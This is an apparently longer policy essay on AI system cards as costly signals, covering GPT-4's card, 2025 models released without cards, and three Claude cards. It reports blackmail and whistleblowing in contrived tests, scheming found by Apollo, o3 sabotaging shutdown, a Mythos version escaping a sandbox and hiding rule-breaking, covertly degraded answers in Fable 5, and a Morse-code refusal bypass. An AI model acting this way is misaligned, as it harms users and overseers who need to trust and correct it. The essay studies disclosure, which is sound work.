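| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | Large investments in test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in an ally's country | Sustained verification of AI systems |
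| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can recover some of the cost | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

The costs behind the GPT-4 system card were mostly sunk, including six months of safety work and the outside experts' time. Such costs show that a company was willing to spend money, but they do not change what it gains by cutting corners afterward.

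A card is better suited to tying a developer's hands, because critics can later quote its public commitments. In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI repeated its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But the company would work out the details case by case, so outsiders would have trouble proving it had broken the promise. A commitment to withhold any model that exceeds a published score would be much easier to enforce.

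A developer can take on installment costs by committing to keep testing a model and updating its card, or to publish a new card with each release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists cards and addenda for even minor updates to the GPT-6 models. Reducible costs are the hardest to apply to system cards, although a developer that pays for good tests may recover some of the money by reusing the tests on later models.

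### The card compared with the delay of Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner chose the GPT-4 system card and Anthropic's delayed release of its chatbot Claude as two cases of companies going beyond public statements. They thought researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks had received the card well. It seemed to them less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company's other actions had overshadowed it.

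Imbrie, Daniels and Toner were thinking mainly of the release of ChatGPT, four months before GPT-4. OpenAI had intended it as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, which other customers were already using widely, and the three presumed that this was why OpenAI had not published comparable safety tests. But ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. The three saw this as the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of the people who labeled its data, and jailbreaks.

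Part of the card supports their diagnosis. OpenAI wrote that it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement can do little to slow a race when a product gives people new and accessible abilities. The description fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not name it. Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, later said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

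Anthropic, by contrast, delayed releasing Claude until another company had released a product of similar ability. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the revenue it might lose as an installment cost. They believed that Anthropic had accepted the loss to encourage responsible norms in the industry and did not plan to recover it by gaining market share.

A delay can be a good signal because a company that cares mainly about being first loses the most by waiting. But outsiders could not see how much revenue Anthropic had given up or how close Claude was to being ready for sale. The same doubt arose in April 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release, as DGI's *The Deferral Trap* describes. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that skeptics wondered whether Anthropic simply lacked the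 computing capacity to serve more customers. Anthropic said its only motive was safety.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had similarly held GPT-4 back for six months of safety work, although it released ChatGPT during those months.

### The dispute between Toner and Altman

Unlike her coauthors, who worked outside OpenAI, Toner was judging a company she helped oversee. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected. Futurism, summarizing an email seen by The New York Times, reported that Altman thought the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. According to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, he then tried to remove her from the board.

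In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that the press had greatly exaggerated the paper's importance. She alleged that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out, and that this had further damaged the board's trust in him. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus quotes her account and criticizes the reply from Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, because he thought it rebutted a claim about safety that she had not made.

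The paper was probably a small part of a larger conflict. Axios (2023) called it one source of tension. The blogger Gwern, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced, considered it a pretext for removing Toner, because her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority to appoint friendlier directors.

The episode provides some evidence about costly signals, because Altman's email suggests he believed public criticism of OpenAI's safety record could harm the company. The reputational penalty in the invented example is therefore plausible. The episode also illustrates what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, in which a signal about someone's intentions becomes outdated because the decision-makers change or change their minds. OpenAI removed its chief executive, reinstated him and replaced most of its board in less than a week, so anyone who had judged the company's intentions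 from its March card had good reason to reassess them.

### Whether publishing faults is costly enough

A defender of the GPT-4 card could reply that candor itself can damage a developer. OpenAI did not have to publish the model's lie to the TaskRabbit worker or its list of ways to kill people for a dollar, and critics could use both against the company. A careless developer's model is also likely to have worse faults, so full disclosure should do that developer more damage, as a useful signal must.

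Disclosing faults signals good intent only if the developer cannot choose which faults to reveal. A careless company could publish a few mild failures and leave out the serious ones. Much of the most alarming text in the GPT-4 card also came from GPT-4-early, which the public never used, and appeared beside a refusal from the released version. The comparison made OpenAI's safety training look good.

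The disclosure of GPT-4-launch's failures is better evidence of candor. The failures reflected badly on a product OpenAI was selling, and anyone with access could try the jailbreaks. OpenAI's statement that ARC had not tested the final model gave critics grounds to argue that the launch was premature. Three later Claude cards provide more evidence of how such admissions hurt developers.

Outsiders also found faults that the original card did not mention. OpenAI later added a paragraph crediting Shane Jones, a software engineer, with discovering that GPT-4 would create images from requests it refused in English if they were written in Morse code. The images came from DALL-E 3, which OpenAI had not yet released when it published the original card in March 2023. A developer has less to gain by hiding such problems when outsiders can find them.

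### What the case leaves open about governments

A comparison of two American companies cannot show what any government concluded from the GPT-4 card. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may see costs differently from governments or from companies in other countries. A month of bad publicity in the United States might seem serious to OpenAI but trivial to officials in Beijing.

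Foreign officials also want to know what the American government intends, and a company cannot speak for it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, developer of the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. They also note that the US government has awarded military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. A card can show that a model refuses to help ordinary users build weapons, but not what the armed forces might do with the same technology.

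In its evaluation of international stability, OpenAI predicted that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand for competing products. That demand would give foreign governments a commercial reason to catch up, in addition to the military reason that a Critical cybersecurity rating can give them.

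## Models released in 2025 without a card

A missing card may suggest that a developer is not careful. Between March and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without a card. Google and xAI published cards weeks later, while OpenAI said it would not publish one for its model. All three had promised governments that they would report on their most capable models.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Grok 4 (xAI) |
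|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 25, 2025 | April 14, 2025 | July 9, 2025 |
| Date of first known card | April 16, 22 days later | None planned | August 20, 42 days later |
| Length | Seven pages and a cover; 17 pages from April 28 | – | About eight pages |
| Promises at issue | White House 2023, G7 code 2023, Seoul 2024 | White House 2023, Seoul 2024 | Seoul 2024 |
| Company's defense | The release was "experimental" | The model was not a frontier model | None at first; an adviser said xAI had run tests |

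### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and several other developers made voluntary commitments to the American government. In the sixth, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to cover safety tests, serious limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. A model was within scope only if it was "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

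Sixteen companies signed a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government listed Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among them, so American and Chinese companies made identical promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promised "public transparency" about how they assess risks, except for sensitive information, and agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders take part.

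The Seoul promises apply to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is broader than the White House scope because it includes models that only match the most advanced ones. But neither text sets a deadline for publication. A company could publish the information a month after release and maintain that it had kept its promise, although people had been using the model without it.

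### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it was hard to argue that the model fell outside either set of promises. On April 2, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published a card a week later. They noted that Google had also accepted a voluntary G7 code with a similar promise to report publicly.

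Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, gave a different reason on April 3. She called the release "experimental" and said a card would follow when the model went into full production. But according to TIME, Google had already offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on April 16. Google listed dangerous-capability tests among those it had run but gave no results from them. It reported other safety results only as changes from an older model. For example, Google said that violations of its content rules for text had dropped by 3.6 percentage points, but not how often the new model still broke those rules.

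Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the card "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or was now withholding results until a model reached all users. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its promises was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

On April 28, Google expanded the card to 17 pages. The Future of Life Institute counted eight pages on severe risks and half a page on outside testing. The biology results remained hard to interpret, but Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on May 9, disclosed that the model had reached an alert threshold for helping cyberattackers. Google sets such thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, to give itself time to prepare. The company concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous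 level, but planned to test more often and speed up work on its safeguards.

Google also wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach dangerous levels. This somewhat supports Bankston's first explanation, because a company that relies on tests of the previous model can release the next one before finishing its own tests. Outsiders would need the test dates to know whether that explanation is right.

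In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on August 29, 60 British parliamentarians accused London-based Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Three more signed later. The campaign group, whose volunteers had written to their representatives, organized the letter. It demanded that Google count any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for its safety reports, and say which outside bodies tested each model and when.

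*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Google said it was fulfilling its commitments. Google partly met the third demand by telling TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute and three other named testers. The institute received the model only after the public release. The letter's strongest complaint was about outside testing, because the Seoul text specifically calls for companies to explain the role of governments, and Google had earlier not answered journalists' questions about it.

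### GPT-4.1

OpenAI's refusal to publish a card for GPT-4.1 was more definite but drew less protest. A day after the launch, TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a spokesperson saying that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and would have no separate card. OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. It released both with a card two days after GPT-4.1.

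Figures in Google's May card support OpenAI's defense. On a set of hard science questions, o3 scored 83.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%. On a test of repairing software, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%, behind o3 and two models that were already available when it was released, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 was probably outside the scope of both sets of promises.

Users still had reason to want a card. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than the earlier GPT-4o, whose tests had shown some risks, though not enough to prevent its release. Kahn and Nolan observed that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1's risks exceeded the limit for release. Even a model that isn't the most capable can be more dangerous than any its users have had before. Reece (2025), a customer, found the missing report "a little concerning" and said that system cards were useful even if they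 gave an imperfect picture.

### Grok 4

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. Eight days after Grok 4 came out, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company had not answered questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

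Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of documentation "reckless". Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar complaint and, according to Futurism, named four other developers that usually publish cards, including China's DeepSeek. Both men worked for competitors, but Marks also pointed to a specific undocumented fault, which was that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI confirmed this and changed the model's instructions.

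xAI dated its card August 20. In its article on the British letter, TIME still reported that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, so either the card went online after that date or the journalists missed it.

The card reported risks that users might have wanted to know about when Grok 4 was released in July. xAI was most concerned about the model's expert-level biology skills. Two versions of the model scored 60% and 71% on written questions from the virology test, far above the human experts' average. On a test of honesty under pressure, the model contradicted its own beliefs in 43% of cases. xAI judged the overall risk low because of its safeguards, including filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. But the card described the safeguards in place when xAI wrote it, so readers could not tell whether the first users had the same protection.

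A large customer can make up for a missing or favorable card by running its own tests, but most users cannot. Microsoft tested Grok 4, which it offers through its cloud service, and found it less aligned than the other models it sold in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on jailbreak tests. Microsoft warned its customers about these results but still offered the model.

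### Why silence could count as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why buyers should be suspicious of a seller who withholds information. They assumed that a seller knows its product's quality and can prove it at no cost. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, and buyers understand all this. A seller with good news will then publish it, so buyers can infer that silent sellers have worse news.

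Suppose five AI developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and readers know the scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes a card, readers expect each developer to have the average score of 50. The developer with 90 can improve its reputation by 40 points by publishing. Once it does, the average of the other four falls to 40, and the developer with 70 has a stronger reason to publish too.

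| Scores of the silent developers | What readers expect of each | What the best one gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the end, only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing a card, and readers can infer exactly how bad it is from the missing card. Economists call this process unraveling. If unraveling worked perfectly, every developer except the worst would choose to publish, and governments would not need to require cards.

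By this reasoning, readers in the spring and summer of 2025 should have assumed the worst about Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The later cards did contain some bad news, the cybersecurity alert and the virology scores, but both companies still judged the risk acceptable, so assuming the worst would probably have been too harsh. This is a weak test of the theory because there are only two cases and the companies wrote the cards themselves.

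### Where the argument breaks down

Cards take staff time, can reveal trade secrets and give critics material. If these drawbacks are as bad for a developer as losing 15 points of reputation, the process in the example stops early. The developer with 50 still publishes, because it gains 20 points. The developer with 30 would gain only 10, so neither it nor the developer with 10 publishes. Readers expect both to score 20 and cannot tell the mediocre developer from the bad one.

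Unraveling also depends on readers noticing that a card is missing. Suppose half of them do not, and go on expecting a silent developer to score 50, while everyone reads the cards that do appear. When only the developers with 30 and 10 remain silent, attentive readers expect 20 and the others expect 50. The average reputation of a silent developer is therefore 35:

(0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 50) = 35

The developer with 30 points now does better by staying silent, even if publishing a card takes away no points. If publishing takes away 15 points, the developer with 50 stays silent too, because it would have 35 points after publishing but an average reputation of 40 if it stayed silent. Reece noticed the missing GPT-4.1 report, but most of the hundreds of millions of people with free access to Gemini had probably never heard of a model card.

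The assumption that sellers cannot lie is also doubtful for AI, because a careless developer can make up results that outsiders cannot check. A developer can also publish a short card that leaves out the most important results, as Google did on April 16. Attentive readers should be suspicious of the missing results, but readers who check only whether a card exists will be satisfied.

OpenAI's case shows how an exemption can weaken the inference that a missing card means bad results. If one developer scores 70 and publishes no card because its model is exempt, and the worst developer scores 10 and publishes none because its results are bad, readers who cannot tell them apart will expect both to score 40. The exemption therefore raises readers' estimate of the worst developer by 30 points. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to decide which models are exempt, or developers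 would have to publish a short explanation with test scores for each exempt model.

A developer may also publish no card because it does not know whether its model is safe. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, complained that without a card nobody could tell whether Google had run any safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An untested model may turn out to be safe, so a missing card does not prove a bad result. But releasing a powerful model without testing it is a separate reason to distrust the developer.

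### How punctual the companies have been since

All three companies have since published cards more promptly. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, the date Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives for the Gemini 3 Pro card. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) likewise matches the date of the Gemini 3.6 Flash card.

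| Model | Release | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Same day |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21, 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026, to selected partners | By October 13 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17, 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 4 Neon | By November 23, 2026, in preview and to approved customers | Not on Google's list that day |

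OpenAI has the most consistent record of the three. It published the GPT-5.4 card alongside the model, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised a card at launch, and *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) discussed the company's safety disclosures for the model during launch week.

xAI's record is harder to judge. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the date November 17, 2025, and describes the model as already available to the public. The company dated xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) April 7, 2026, and has also published cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. The emphasis has changed as well. The Grok 4 card opened with the model's dangers, but xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives its main purpose as describing the model's strengths and limits, so that readers know where it is most useful.

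Public criticism may have encouraged these changes, but so may new legal duties to publish. The timing does not show which mattered more.

The gap between release and card has largely closed for models that anyone can use, but it remains for models first offered to a limited group. Google's partners had Argon for up to 13 days before its card appeared. By November 23, 2026, Google was offering Neon in a preview of its security tool CodeMender and, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), had made a version for cyber defense generally available to approved customers. Google may consider the Argon documents sufficient for both models, or may plan to add a Neon card later. The British parliamentarians' definition of deployment would not settle whether Neon needs its own card, because it covers models open to the public, and some of the most capable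 models now go to selected customers first.

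## Three Claude system cards that disclosed unwelcome facts

Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 on the day it announced each model. All three included facts that a more cautious company might have left out. Reactions to the cards help test a common argument against disclosure, that the public punishes candid companies and leaves secretive ones alone.

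### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

In the Opus 4 card of May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Testers gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values and was more capable.

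Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Opus 4 had other choices, it strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to managers. The 84% is therefore the rate in one contrived situation, not an estimate of how often the model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. Anthropic considered such extreme actions rare and hard to provoke in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones.

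The headlines left this out. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is typical, and PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline. The articles were more careful. PC Gamer told readers the figure needed context, and Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived".

A second finding also caused anger. When testers gave Opus 4 evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a computer and an instruction to take initiative, it frequently locked the users out or emailed journalists and the police. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reported a backlash on social media over this "ratting behavior". Some people argued that the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic.

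Outsiders soon got OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and xAI's Grok-3-mini to alert the authorities as Opus 4 had, according to thezvi's *Claude 4 You*. Goldman reported that Palisade Research, an outside testing group, found that o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told to allow itself to be shut down.

Those tests did not involve blackmail. The main evidence that other companies' models would also blackmail people came from Anthropic. Willison reported that it later tested 16 models and said the problem was not unique to its own. Anthropic had an interest in that result, so an independent replication would be more convincing. thezvi quotes David Manheim's comparison with a car company that alone publishes how many people its cars kill. Such a company would look far more dangerous than its competitors, but it would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number.

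Critics can fairly complain that the card gave too little detail to assess the blackmail result. Anthropic described the test in three paragraphs of a card about 120 pages long. It did not report how many times it had run the test, how often earlier models had resorted to blackmail, or how much the rate rose when the new system had different values. Anthropic published more information with its study of 16 models, but by then most people had already read the headlines.

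Another passage received less attention but was potentially more damaging. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the card. Anthropic thought the main cause was that the early version obeyed harmful instructions too readily, a fault it largely corrected in later training, but it had no results from the same tests on the final model. Outsiders could try similar scenarios on the public version of Opus 4, but they could not check Apollo's finding or confirm that the problem had gone away.

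### Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking ability

The Mythos Preview card of April 7, 2026, was Anthropic's first for a model it did not make generally available. Anthropic explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to partners that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its safety framework had not required it to hold the model back.

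Defenders could learn from the card roughly how dangerous such a model would be. In a test based on real flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview exploited four bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. But it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. These failures suggest that ordinary precautions still help.

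In the card, Anthropic also made admissions about its own conduct. During a test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. In rare cases, early versions broke rules and tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents inside the company and acknowledged that it had not known how risky these versions were when its staff started using them. Outsiders could not check this account, but they might never have heard of the incidents without the card.

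Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders about Mythos on the day its system card came out, to make sure that banks were protecting their systems. White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

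The government probably acted on what Anthropic had told it directly, since officials are unlikely to have read 244 pages and arranged a meeting with bank chiefs on the same day. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes a private briefing for the heads of five banks and says that Anthropic worked with the federal government on the restricted release.

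Mythos remained part of policy debates for months. By early May, officials in several countries had met banks to discuss it, and the White House was considering rules for releasing new models after safety tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). In June, a letter to Bessent on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) cited the model in objecting to cuts in the number of bank examiners. The public announcement alone could have prompted all of this attention.

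Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that governments around the world were seeking access to Mythos and similar models to find out what they would face once attackers had the same abilities. A confidence-building measure is supposed to reduce such worries, but the news about Mythos gave foreign governments a reason to want the model, or one like it, for themselves.

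### How the hacking claims held up

The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours. It succeeded in three of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. It advised organizations to install updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

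The institute, like the testers in Anthropic's card, found that the model could not finish a simulation of industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* soon reported that a newer version had completed all of the institute's simulations.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) compared the public evidence for two abilities that an attacker needs, finding flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some skeptics had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had looked at results from an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic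 gave its partners.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an equally large search with older models might also have found many more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

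Epoch AI thought Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws might be that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Overall, Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. The outside evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws better than its claim about finding them.

Glasswing partners benefited most among defenders because they could use the model itself. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models including Mythos had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Other defenders had to rely on public documents and the partners' fixes.

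The hacking results were partly welcome to Anthropic, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's capability. Disclosing the incidents with early versions is better evidence of candor because they made Anthropic's safety checks look inadequate.

### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden limits

The Fable 5 card of June 9, 2026, disclosed that Anthropic had decided to make the model less effective, without telling the user, if the model detected requests for help with developing frontier AI, such as building the systems used to train large models. For risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, users would see that an older model had taken over. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) quoted the original, in which Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1%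 of organizations.

For those organizations the effect could have been large. If 0.1% of organizations sent 0.1% of all requests and accounted for all the affected traffic, Anthropic would have weakened the answers to about 30% of their requests:

0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

The real share would be lower if these organizations used the model more than most. Still, the overall average understated how significant the policy could be for an AI research group.

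Anthropic said in the card that it worried about helping other developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms alone would not stop the developers most willing to break them. The company later gave a separate reason for hiding the limits, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with fewer mistakes.

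The main objection was that hidden limits make every poor answer suspect. A user who got a weak answer, even one whom the policy did not affect, could not tell whether the question was too hard, the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered. Researchers who compare models would have the same difficulty, because a low score might reflect the limits rather than the model's ability.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* took the argument further. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its published statement of how the model should behave, says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it falls short. Anthropic had trained the model toward that standard and then added a system that plausibly made it do the opposite. Forethought pointed out that a company could use the same technique to make an impartial model favor a particular firm or government, perhaps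 only for certain users, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

Criticism began within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who had criticized the first transparency index, as calling the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it supported the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, however, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, although they could frustrate users.

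Within two days Anthropic apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and announced it would make the limits visible. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer the affected requests, and users would see each time this happened. Developers who connect their own software to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests. It kept the restriction itself, although Willison would have preferred that it be dropped.

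Anthropic also rewrote the card. It recorded the change in the card's log and kept a short section on the first version, but anyone who wants the exact original wording needs an outside copy such as Willison's.

### What candor cost Anthropic

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic disclosed | Blackmail in a contrived test; Apollo's advice against deploying an early version | Strong hacking ability; misbehavior by early versions | Hidden limits on help with frontier AI development |
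| Could outsiders check it? | They could run similar tests on the public model, but not on the early version | Testers with access could check the hacking ability, but not the incidents | Users could hardly have detected the limits on their own |
| Did anyone act? | Outsiders tested other models; Anthropic published a larger study | Governments warned banks and partners fixed flaws, mainly because of briefings and access to the model | Anthropic made the limits visible |
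| Effect on trust in Anthropic | Some people said it fell; thezvi praised the company | Outside tests supported part of the hacking claims; some skeptics saw hype | It fell among many AI researchers; the reversal repaired some of the damage |

The last row is based on public comments, mostly from people with strong opinions about AI. Surveys of customers or officials before and after each card was published would be better evidence.

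The documented consequences for Anthropic were hostile headlines, angry posts, a public apology and a change to one product. The reports on these episodes do not describe customers leaving. The most severe measure against Fable 5 was the export controls that the Trump administration imposed for about two weeks in June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the administration cited security concerns. Those concerns were separate from the hidden limits, so the controls are not evidence that the government punished Anthropic for disclosing the limits.

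The claim that punishment makes other companies more secretive is still mostly a prediction. In May 2025, Goldman thought the reaction to Opus 4 could lead Anthropic's rivals to disclose less, and mentioned Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's missing card for GPT-4.1. Both companies made those decisions before the Opus 4 card came out, so the backlash could not have caused them. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google were publishing far longer safety documents. They may still have left out embarrassing results, and outsiders would find such omissions hard to detect, but the visible trend is toward more disclosure.

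Anthropic hoped for the opposite effect. Before the launch of Opus 4, one of its product leaders told Goldman that the company wanted to press other laboratories to improve safety. The longer documents from OpenAI and Google are consistent with that pressure having worked, though they may have other causes. Anthropic itself continued to disclose unwelcome facts after the backlash, including the incidents with Mythos Preview and the limits on Fable 5.

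Fable 5 drew the most severe reaction, but most critics objected to the policy, not to its disclosure. Some wanted more candor, because Anthropic had put the policy in one paragraph of a 319-page card. A cynical company could still conclude that it should leave its next hidden policy out of the card, since users probably would not have noticed the limits on their own.

Candor is the safer choice only if a company expects its secrets to come out, and Forethought suggests a way to make exposure more likely. Companies would pledge to disclose prominently any intervention that changes a model's answers in particular cases. Employees who discovered a breach would then have good grounds to report it. Forethought concedes that the pledge would give only weak protection until outsiders can verify it.

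## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has given outsiders unpublished evidence so they can check some of its safety claims, most extensively those in its risk reports. METR, the research group that estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work, has reviewed these reports since 2025 and publishes its disagreements with the company.

### What a risk report adds to a card

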